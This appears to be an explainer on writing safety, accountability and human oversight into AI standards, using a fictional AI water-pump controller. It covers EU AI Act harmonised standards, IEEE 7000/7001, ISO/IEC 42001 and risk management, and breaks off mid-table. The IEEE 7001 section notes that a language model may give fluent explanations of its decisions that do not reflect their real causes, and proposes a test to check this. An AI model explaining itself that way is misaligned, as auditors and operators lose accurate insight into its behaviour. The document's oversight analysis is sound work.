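# Writing safety, accountability and human oversight into AI engineering standards, and keeping those standards current

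## What technical standards are and how they bind AI developers

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or guidance for products, systems or processes. Experts agree on its text, and a recognised body publishes it. Standards can cover anything from the thread of a bolt or the shape of a plug to how a factory keeps its records. A standard is not binding by itself, but in many trades a product that ignores the relevant one is almost impossible to sell. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also been writing documents for artificial intelligence. Some of these address aims that legislators have stated only in broad terms: that an AI system should be safe, that somebody should answer for what it does, and that a person must be able to intervene.

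Suppose a company sells a city's water utility an AI controller that sets the pressure at the pumps. (The case is fictional and its figures are illustrative.) The network has 60 pumps and serves 300,000 people. Every five minutes the controller chooses new pressures from sensor readings and a demand forecast, while one operator per shift watches from a control room. Old mains burst if the pressure is too high, and if it is too low, hydrants run weak and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. This use can fall under the high-risk category for critical infrastructure in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act calls the company the provider, because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the utility the deployer, because it uses the system.

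### Who writes standards

The best-known international standards bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national bodies, one per country, which send the experts and cast the votes. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

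Europe has three recognised standards bodies: CEN for general subjects, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. IEEE, a worldwide professional association of engineers, also writes standards, with individuals and companies taking part rather than countries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government institute, so it can publish frameworks and guidance without a vote of national members. Its best-known publication on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework.

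Consensus in standards work means general agreement with no sustained opposition on an important point from any significant group. It doesn't require unanimity, but committees work through objections comment by comment, and a determined minority can hold up a text for a long time. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's in-house scientists, reported that just agreeing on what new AI standards should cover had tested the limits of the committees' decision-making. The cost of attending also limits who takes part. The Commission's request for AI standards requires measures to bring in small firms and societal groups, and the Commission says a fellowship scheme for standards work has given more than 900 European experts a total of over €7 million.

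### What a standard can require, and of whom

The force of a sentence in a standard depends on its verb. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. For example, if a clause said that the operator "shall" be able to return any pump to manual control, a provider that left out the manual control could not claim conformity, but it could if the clause said "should" instead.

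Some documents contain no requirements, and the Joint Research Centre points out that these cannot have the legal effect that EU law gives to certain standards. This explains why two committees were working on human oversight in July 2026. SC 42 was preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which is guidance according to its title, while JTC 21 was drafting prEN 18229-3 because the Commission had asked for a standard that could support the AI Act.

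Whether a standard applies to an organisation or to a system matters just as much to a buyer. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, so an auditor who certifies a company against it examines how the company governs its AI work. A certified company could still sell a pump controller that bursts water mains. The Joint Research Centre also objects that the existing international standards mostly concern risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For a similar reason, the European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the quality management that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. This became EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the Act. EN 18286 also applies to organisations,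 and other documents cover whether the pump controller itself behaves as it should.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) retells the classic case of electrical safety standards. In 1894 property insurers, faced with a new cause of fires, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to write safety standards for electrical equipment and test products against them. No law required the UL mark, but insurers came to use it to decide whether to cover a risk, and retailers and wholesale buyers used it to decide what to stock. Legal codes and court decisions followed. In 1996, for instance, UL introduced a standard for a type of circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects arcing, and by 1999 the US National Electrical Code required such breakers. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000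 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though the breakers are unlikely to account for all of the drop.

An AI standard can become binding in the same ways, most simply through a contract. If the water utility's tender names a standard and the provider signs the contract, failing to meet the standard breaches the contract, regardless of AI law.

Insurance binds developers to standards partly through the contract and partly through price. An underwriter who sees a recognised certificate has less to investigate and can offer cover sooner. The certificate can also become a condition of the cover. Trout and colleagues cite ISO 27001, the information-security standard, where a lapsed or misrepresented certification can lead to a dispute over whether the insurer has to pay.

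Courts come in when something has gone wrong and a judge or jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. American courts often reason with the Hand formula. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of the harm, and *L* the size of the loss. A defendant who skipped the precaution was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a pressure-relief valve costs €40,000 and would have cut the chance of a €10 million flood by one percentage point, then *P* × *L* is €100,000 and the utility should have bought the valve. The hard part is usually establishing which precautions a reasonable operator would have considered. A widely used standard is good evidence of that, but rarely conclusive. Trout and colleagues note that under US common law certification will almost never settle the case by itself, although the paperwork it generates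 helps the defence. They also note that US courts judging cybersecurity rarely refer to ISO 27001 and use NIST's framework instead, apparently because it is free and comes from a government body. They expect NIST's AI framework to win out over ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way. Their forecast is plausible, and it means that a document with no "shall" requirements may count for more in a US court than a certifiable standard.

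Legislators can shorten this process by writing a standard into law, either as an obligation or as a defence for certified firms. They risk locking everyone into a bad standard, or a good one that becomes outdated.

### The European route from law to standard and back

In the EU, law and technical standards are formally linked. Since 1985, much EU product legislation has stated only the essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same. Its detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in the uses or products that the Act singles out, and cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

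The pump controller looks high-risk under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water in the category, but excludes a tool that forecasts demand on an electricity grid whose safety functions run separately. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems used solely for aspects of optimisation or automation unrelated to safety, but still counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That appears to cover even a controller sold purely to save electricity, since a bad pressure setting can contaminate drinking water.

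The category may not cover the software that runs a utility's pumps, for two reasons. Recital 55 of the Act, in the copy that DATUREX hosts, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function", which fits a pressure alarm better than pump-control software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also narrow the category. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the guidelines confine it to deployers officially designated as a "critical entity", so the same controller would not be covered in an undesignated utility. A utility need not tell its supplier whether it is designated. It can instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents, which binds the supplier by contract even if the Act does not.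 Where the category applies, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

With the legal requirements in place, the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the provisions that need supporting standards and sets target dates. It adopted its first request for AI in May 2023, which CEN and CENELEC accepted. The request covers ten subjects, including human oversight. The Commission later drew up a replacement to match the final text of the AI Act.

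JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Experts join through their national bodies (Luxembourg, a small country, has 28 delegates on its national AI committee), and Commission officials attend as observers and counsellors but do not write the text. Agreements with ISO and IEC allow the committee to adopt international standards where these fit the law. Each draft harmonised standard includes an Annex Z, which maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission review this mapping. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the standard's legal effect and makes litigation more likely.

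The national bodies then circulate the draft for public enquiry and collect comments. After the committee deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result as a European Standard, with the prefix EN. The standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 had been published by the end of July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a cited standard. Most of the others were still drafts that summer.

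Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a system that meets the cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission has explained that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity, and an authority with good evidence can still do so. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission slightly overstated this effect by writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". EN 18286 therefore gives the pump company no presumption of conformity on human oversight.

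The company must also show that it meets the standard, through a process called conformity assessment. Either the maker or an outside body may carry this out. Among the uses on the Act's own list, only biometric systems can currently require an outside body, so the maker of a pump controller would assess its own product.

A provider could also ignore the harmonised standard, which is voluntary, and meet the legal requirements by its own methods, but then it has to defend those methods point by point. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided that no harmonised standard has been cited in the Official Journal or is likely to be within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity, and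 a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The Commission has to repeal them once a harmonised standard on the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal.

### Hard to specify, and soon out of date

A boiler standard can specify a wall thickness, and any competent laboratory will get the same measurement. There is no comparable measurement for the requirement that a person be able to intervene. The operator in the control room may have a working override button and never press it, because the screen showed no sign of trouble or because the controller had been right every night for a year. The Joint Research Centre concedes that it may be impossible to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system in advance. It expects standards to specify how a provider must select, build in and test these measures. Accountability is similarly hard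 to specify, because a log can record which version of the software set the pressure without establishing who should have stopped it.

Even safety, the most familiar of the three aims, is hard to write into an AI standard. Many AI models can give different outputs for the same input, so one successful test proves less than it would for a valve, and a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that does little harm in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. In their scheme, the general standard provides the methods and a profile for each sector sets the thresholds. Somebody would still have to write the profile for water supply. JTC 21's main projects in July 2026 included a report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but nothing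 specific to water supply.

Much of a standard's value comes from its stability. A provider can design to it over several years, a laboratory can invest in test equipment, and a buyer can compare two certificates knowing that they mean the same thing. But AI systems change within months. According to Trout and colleagues, a committee must therefore either revise its specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or fall back on phrases such as "state of the art", which give users and auditors little guidance.

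Published standards already differ widely in how specific they are and how often they are revised. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, prescribes particular safeguards against hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact), and its publisher revises it every quarter. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucination, and its revision cycle is probably about five years. This comparison comes from an interested party, since the lead author and two others work for the company behind AIUC-1, but they acknowledge that their own standard is more burdensome and "something of a moving target". The water utility would have reason to want some features of both standards, because it keeps its pumps for decades and cannot rewrite its procedures every three months, but its supplier may retrain the controller several times a year.

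## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that contain "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable, and methods for testing and assessing compliance. In practice, a criterion is objectively verifiable if two auditors who examine the same system separately reach the same verdict. The request gives little guidance on making human oversight verifiable in this way. Its general part says that the section on oversight will set requirements for sector-specific rules, but that section consists of two sentences telling the committees to cover everything in Article 14 of the AI Act. The committees therefore have to work out for themselves how an auditor could check that a person is able to intervene.

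### From "the operator can stop the system" to a test record

A principle reaches an auditor through a chain of steps. Legislators turn it into a legal requirement, a committee writes a clause, an engineer builds something to satisfy the clause, and a test of what the engineer built produces evidence. In the water network, the principle is that a person must be able to intervene. Article 14 turns this into a requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, where appropriate, interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it no longer threatens harm. Suppose the committee's first draft of a clause reads:

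> The operator shall be able to stop the system at any time.

A provider could satisfy this with a menu item that closes the controller's program. The pumps would then keep running at the last pressures they received, which may be exactly the ones the operator wanted to escape. Another provider could cut the power to all 60 pumps, and the pressure would fall until dirty groundwater seeped into the mains. Both designs "stop the system", and an auditor who wanted to fail them would find no grounds in the clause. A checkable version has to settle what stops, how fast, and what the pumps do next (the figures are illustrative):

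> The control room shall have a stop control that works without the AI controller's software. Within 10 seconds of its use, the AI controller shall be unable to change any pump setting, and every pump shall run under its local regulator at a set pressure of 3 to 5 bar. The AI controller shall regain control only when an operator restores it.

To meet this clause, the provider might fit each pumping station with a relay that switches the pumps from the controller's signal to a local regulator. Technicians then press the stop control 30 times, at peak demand and at night, with the controller's computer frozen, and with the data link to one station cut. The cut link is the hardest case because the stop signal cannot reach the station, so the relay has to switch over by itself when it loses contact. Instruments at the pumps, rather than the controller, record the times. The evidence consists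 of those records, the hardware and software versions, the wiring diagram, the testers' names, and any failed trials.

This test measures times and switch positions, which don't depend on what the AI model has learned, so the provider can retrain the controller without invalidating the result, as long as nobody changes the relays. A clause about how well the controller chooses pressures would be much harder to test, because the model's outputs can vary from run to run. For such cases, Bisconti and Galisai propose redefining reproducibility to mean that the measured property stays stable when two laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way, even if their outputs differ. The laboratories should also report the variance they observe.

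A system can pass the stop test even if the clause is the wrong requirement. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021) separates verification ("is this system right?") from validation ("is this the right system?"). The 30 trials verify the stop control, but they don't test whether 10 seconds is soon enough to keep a bad setting from bursting a main, or whether the operator would notice the bad setting at all.

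Contracts and company policies contain the same kind of vague clause. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, analyzes the promise that AI outputs "shall be subject to human review", which omits who reviews, what they see, how much time they have, and whether they can reject an output without penalty. The article separates the stated control (the promise) from the operating control (whatever makes the review happen) and from the evidence that it happened. A drafter can use this distinction to check a clause quickly, since one that describes only the stated control gives an auditor nothing to examine but the promise.

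### Four forms of requirement

The checkable stop clause mixes two forms of requirement. It prescribes part of the design, by demanding a stop control that works without the controller's software, and it sets a performance target of 10 seconds. Such mixtures are normal. The Mercatus Center quotes the view that design and performance standards are the end points of a spectrum, with few real rules at either end. Two further forms regulate how the provider works and how it argues its case. All four could apply to the stop function, again with illustrative clauses:

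| Form | Example | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | Each pumping station shall have a hard-wired relay of a stated type. | By inspection, that the relay is there and is of the right type |
| Performance | Within 10 seconds of a stop command, the AI controller shall be unable to change any pump setting. | By measurement, that the system meets the limit under the test conditions |
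| Process | The provider shall list the ways in which the stop function could fail, and review the list after each retraining. | From records and interviews, that the work took place |
| Reasoned argument | The provider shall justify, with evidence, the claim that an operator can stop the controller before it causes harm. | By critical reading, that the evidence exists and supports each step |

A prescribed design is the easiest kind of requirement to check, but usually the quickest to become outdated. The relay clause becomes an obstacle once somebody invents a better switch. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, add that prescriptive rules fail when the assumptions behind them change or turn out to be incomplete. People can also game a prescribed design by complying only with its wording, for example by installing the right type of relay but putting the button that operates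 it in a locked cabinet.

Performance requirements last longer, because 10 seconds means the same whatever the hardware, but companies can game the test instead. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, by law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, reviews past cases. Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected when they were connected to laboratory equipment, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limits for pollutants. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. After some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to favour responsiveness. The makers disputed that this was illegal but settled for $83 million, which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as the largest enforcement settlement the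 US Environmental Protection Agency had obtained by then.

Official test results can also diverge from real-world performance without a scandal. A research brief from the Cato Institute compared laboratory ratings of fuel consumption with the actual consumption of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. The gap widened sharply once European taxes and standards began to reward low laboratory ratings. A test can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. Early American air bags, which met a performance standard that required crash dummies the size of an average man, killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

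The same could happen with the pump controller. A provider that knows the test scenarios can train the model on them, and scenarios from mild summers will not show how the model behaves in a drought. The number in a performance clause may stay valid for decades, but the test has to be renewed regularly. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require periodic updates to the collections of stress tests that providers use.

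Process requirements are useful where nobody can prescribe a design or measure the result. Regulators have applied them to food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention, the three cases in *Management-Based Regulation* by Coglianese and Lazer. These requirements go out of date slowly because they don't specify a technology. For the same reason, they may rule out very little, and a provider can game them with paperwork. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who is allowed to reject any output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. The approval records would be complete even if the reviewer had clicked through the items without checking them.

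An assurance case is a reasoned argument that sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the risk that remains. Bisconti and Galisai favour this form for AI because nobody can explain the inner workings of many models in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. They admit that assessors need an agreed template and vocabulary before they can challenge such arguments properly. The weakness is that whoever writes the case knows the conclusion in advance and chooses the evidence, while the assessor usually knows less about the system. The requirement to make an argument rarely needs updating, but the provider has to revise the argument itself whenever it retrains the model or the operating conditions change.

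A recital in the Commission's request describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, yet the annex allows "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications. Design and performance clauses best meet the benchmark of objectively verifiable criteria. Process clauses are harder to verify, because two auditors can agree that a provider held its review meeting but may well disagree about whether the meeting was any good.

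### New Zealand's leaking buildings

A performance requirement with no test behind it proved very costly for New Zealand. A 1986 review found that the country's prescriptive building rules left little scope for cheaper alternatives, and a performance-based code replaced them on 1 January 1993. Builders could still follow officially approved solutions, but they could also propose their own if these met the code. The Department of Building and Housing's *New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture* requires "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, and walls that keep out water that could cause "undue dampness", but it gives no number for either phrase.

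From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes these houses as having no eaves and a continuous outer skin of fibre cement or plaster. Many lacked a drainage gap behind the skin, and from 1995 the timber frame was often untreated. Wind drove rain into the joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 were affected, and that dealing with a likely 42,000 of them would cost NZ$11.3 billion. The NZ Herald reports a later estimate by the author Peter Dyer of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion.

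*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports that the official inquiries found too little detail in the moisture requirement, no approved methods for addressing weathertightness, and an inadequate system for certifying cladding products. Local councils and private certifiers could not judge whether an unfamiliar wall would perform. Developers could choose where to build and whether to use the council or a private certifier, so approval standards fell towards those of the most lenient approver. Responsibility was also unclear. Layton reports that a 2009 government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while many builders thought it was the council's.

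A trade-press column in Building Today objects that not one leaking building complied with the code. That may well be true. The code's wording prohibited the damage all along, but the people who approved the plans had no way to detect a violation until the walls were wet. A requirement that an inspector can apply only after the harm may help the owner sue, but it does little to prevent the damage.

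Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the usual conclusion that performance-based regulation failed. Citing Layton's rough calculation, they put the net cost of the reform at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset. They call the evidence for such a gain inconclusive. Their account of why the houses leaked is more useful to a standards writer. Builders adopted the house style, the cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for unrelated reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry, and hardly anyone considered their combined effect. A water utility could make the same mistake if it removed the local pump regulators one year to save on maintenance and the night operator the next, even if each change looked harmless on its own. A standard therefore needs tests of the whole system as well as of its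 parts.

Both official inquiries still supported the performance-based approach. A new Building Act in 2004 moved partway back towards prescription, and the government strengthened the documents beneath the code. According to Building CodeHub's *Verification Method E2/VM1*, the official method has cited a standard for testing façades since August 2011. Building Performance's *Acceptable solutions and verification methods* describes the current approved solution, which contains a matrix for scoring a building's risk of leaking and choosing the cladding accordingly. The code still uses the phrase "undue dampness", but inspectors now have something to measure and builders have a detailed design to copy. This fits the Regulatory Toolkit's *Leaky and Weathertight homes*, which concludes from the case that performance rules are easier to enforce when the measures are observable and relevant to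 the goal.

### IEEE 7000: from values to system requirements

People in New Zealand agreed that houses should be dry, but with a new kind of system it may be unclear which concerns the requirements should serve. IEEE 7000-2021 prescribes a process for identifying them. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the edition that ISO and IEC adopted, lists five parts in its contents: exploring the context of use, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing against risks to them, and managing transparency.

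*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how the project team and a broad group of stakeholders consider three questions from moral philosophy: which values the system would help or harm at scale, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which principles the team members themselves would want to preserve. The developers are supposed to do this without starting from a ready-made list. In Vienna, one group of students who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical issue in a shop's system for tracking elderly customers. Another group had no list but visited the shop, and learned that the customers cared most about getting help on the spot.

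The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that make up each value, such as informed consent. Management and stakeholder representatives rank the core values, taking existing law and guidelines into account. Each pair of value and quality then becomes an "ethical value requirement", for example that users can consent easily, based on information that laypeople understand. The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. A numbered Value Register records every step from core value to control.

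In the water network, interviews might turn up a resident who has kidney dialysis at home and needs steady water pressure. Engineers who thought only about burst mains could easily overlook this need. The core value would be health and the quality would be an uninterrupted supply. The requirement might be that pressure at registered addresses never stays below 2 bar for more than five minutes (illustrative figures). One threat is a demand forecast that misses a heatwave, and the control could be a minimum pressure that the AI controller cannot override.

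An auditor can follow the numbers in the register from value to control and see where a link is missing, but cannot verify that the team talked to the right people or ranked the values well. The requirements may also fall short of the Commission's benchmark. Spiekermann and Winkler say that requirements should contain qualifying adjectives such as "easy" and "comprehensible for laypeople", or even testable thresholds, which are far more useful to an auditor. They also report that the approach uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from case studies by a colleague and Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

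### IEEE 7001: transparency in levels

IEEE 7001-2021 makes transparency, which seems hard to measure, checkable by setting out levels of it for different groups of people. The draft described by Winfield and colleagues distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each defined level specifies something that is either demonstrably present or not. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published version has five levels for each group.

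In the draft, a robot reaches level 1 for accident investigators if it has a device that records the situation around it. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions. Level 3 requires the log to follow an open or industry standard and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. For users, level 1 requires a manual, level 2 an interactive simulation, and level 3 a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?"

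The working group deliberately set most levels above the practice of 2021, which gives the scale some protection against going out of date. However, a system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want the level stated for every group. A buyer can also use the scale to write a specification. In Winfield and colleagues' example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, the maker has to justify stopping at level 3 for investigators, and its reason is that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A maker that retrains its pump controller several times a year could not give this reason.

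The present-or-absent test works well for a log but less well for an explanation. A language model can answer "why did you just do that?" fluently, so the function would be easy to demonstrate, but the answer may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. The draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to those causes, so to check level 3 properly, an auditor would have to compare the explanations with what actually drove the decisions. For instance, the auditor could change the sensor reading that the system gave as its reason and see whether the decision changes.

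### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, applies process requirements to a whole organisation. Managers have to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit their own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor samples the records, interviews staff and certifies the organisation for a stated scope.

Critics object that a company can pass such an audit and be certified without anyone pressing the stop button. Two certified companies may also tolerate very different risks, since the certificate sets no common limit on risk to the public. The vacuum cleaner example suggests that a management certificate might count for little. Winfield and colleagues credit the maker's certificate for ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, with level 1 of transparency towards lawyers, the lowest level above none.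 To satisfy safety certifiers, the same company has to get the robot itself certified and describe how it validated the design.

Defenders reply that nobody should read a management certificate in isolation. Under the Commission's request, the standards on quality management must form a single system with those on the request's other subjects. A standard that depends on another must state this clearly, and may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other covers.

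A better argument for the certificate than the division of labour is that a management audit examines how the provider handles updates, which a stop test cannot do. A product test covers one version of the controller, and Bisconti and Galisai point out that repeating a full evaluation after every update can be prohibitively expensive. Between tests, the utility depends on the provider to notice when an update matters and to rerun the right checks.

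The reply works only if the system standards exist and buyers ask for them. Most of the European ones are still drafts, so a provider can have a management certificate but no harmonised standard to cite for the product. Until that changes, the water utility can write the stop clause into its own contract. It should also check that any certificate covers the team that retrains the controller, and ask for the stop-test records of the version it is about to install.

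## Requiring safety: risk control, failure rates and safety cases

A stop control helps only after something has gone wrong, so a safety standard also has to address how often things may go wrong. Committees have approached this in two ways. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, prescribes a process for finding and reducing risks but lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, sets numerical limits on how often such a function may fail. Both approaches are hard to apply to a controller that has learned its behaviour from data.

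### The risk process in prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for public enquiry in May 2026. German readers could comment on the bilingual edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), until 11 November, so details may still change. Until the standard is final, providers can use non-binding advice such as the *Risk management guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

The official sample of CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A provider traces each risk along a chain that begins with a hazard, a potential source of harm. In the water network, one hazard is the dirty groundwater around leaking pipes. A risk scenario appears to be the course of events that brings people into contact with the hazard, judging by where the term appears in the draft's annexes. For example, a pressure sensor's reading might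 stick at 4 bar on a hot evening, so the controller keeps the pumps low while half a district waters its gardens. The real pressure drops and groundwater seeps into the pipes. Now 2,000 households are in a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Harm occurs if somebody drinks the water and falls ill.

The provider then estimates the risk. Suppose a sensor freezes unnoticed on such an evening once in ten years, groundwater gets in on one of five such occasions, and on half of those somebody falls ill before the utility can warn people. The probability of harm is then

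0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 per year,

or about once a century (illustrative figures). The draft's definition of risk takes in people's chance of avoiding the harm, so a faster warning system would legitimately lower the estimate. The weak point of the calculation is how the controller responds to the frozen sensor. The sensor's manufacturer has failure statistics, but nobody has them for a model that finished training last month.

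Harm in the draft means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. A burst main that floods an empty car park counts only if it could lead to one of these, so a utility that also wants protection against property damage needs a contract clause. The provider also has to examine which characteristics of the system affect risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) names the level of autonomy as one for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The provider would record which actions need a person.

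If a risk is too high, the provider must reduce it in a set order of preference. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German association of electrical engineers, gives the order as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The safest design for the water network would be pumps that physically cannot push the mains past their limit. A protective measure would be a device that takes over when the pressure leaves its range. A warning in the manual comes last because it works only if the operator remembers it. VDE reads Article 9 of the AI Act as setting no priority among measures, so on that reading the standard would be adding the order to the law.

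The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The provider evaluates it for each hazard and then for the system as a whole, because small risks add up. Forty hazards that each cause harm once in a thousand years will together cause harm about once in 25 years. According to VDE, a provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. After the sale, the provider has to keep collecting information from the system's use and act on it, for instance if sensors freeze every summer.

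### Who decides what is acceptable

The whole process depends on what level of risk is "acceptable", and the draft does not fix that level. It requires providers to set their own objective criteria, under a policy for which their management is responsible. In February 2026 the standards committee's newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), still described the document as containing methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk, and reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the May draft makes clear that providers set the level themselves. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", so a provider cannot simply adopt whatever level its product reaches, but the provider interprets those values.

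ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is a respectable precedent for this. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer, and makers of pacemakers and of tongue depressors can both use it. A single number for all AI systems would be open to Bisconti and Galisai's objection to thresholds that apply across sectors. It would also become outdated as technology improved and people came to expect more.

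EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper from a network of digital rights groups, objects that industry dominates the European standards bodies. It opposes using harmonised standards for decisions that need democratic authority. Setting a limit on how many people a water system may make ill in a century looks like such a decision.

But if the standard leaves the number out, the company that wants to sell the controller chooses it, not a parliament. The law doesn't supply a number either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in any official document from the Act's impact assessment to the Commission's guidelines. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Act's demand for "appropriate" accuracy and robustness. An auditor therefore has to ask the provider. A checklist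 in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), based on the Act's test of residual risk, includes the question of how the provider defines acceptable residual risk. A careless provider can answer that as fluently as a careful one. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two makers could then meet the same standard even though one tolerates a contamination every ten years and the other every thousand.

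Public authorities can set such numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Whoever creates a risk between these two levels must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. These figures apply across many industries, which weakens the claim that no general level is possible.

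Fundamental rights have no comparable scale. Prinzie's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum for standards experts, gives the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a course. Benefits to others typically cannot make up for such an infringement, and Prinzie knows of no established method for deciding how many such errors are acceptable. The draft has an annex on the question, but its writers have little earlier work to draw on. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards and the CE mark had never before been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

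For physical safety, the draft's choice is defensible if someone other than the provider, such as a regulator or the buyer, sets the numerical limit. The water utility can write its own limit into the tender. It should also ask when the provider set its acceptability criteria, because criteria written after the test results are known prove very little.

### Failure rates under IEC 61508

Factories, railways and power stations have worked with numerical limits for decades. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a device doing its job at the right moment. It applies to a safety function, such as "if the pressure exceeds the limit, switch the pumps to their local regulators", and to the sensor, logic and relay that carry it out. Engineers use the risk analysis to work out how much the function must reduce the risk, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL),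 from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates.

| Level | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures | Function needed at most once a year: failures when needed |
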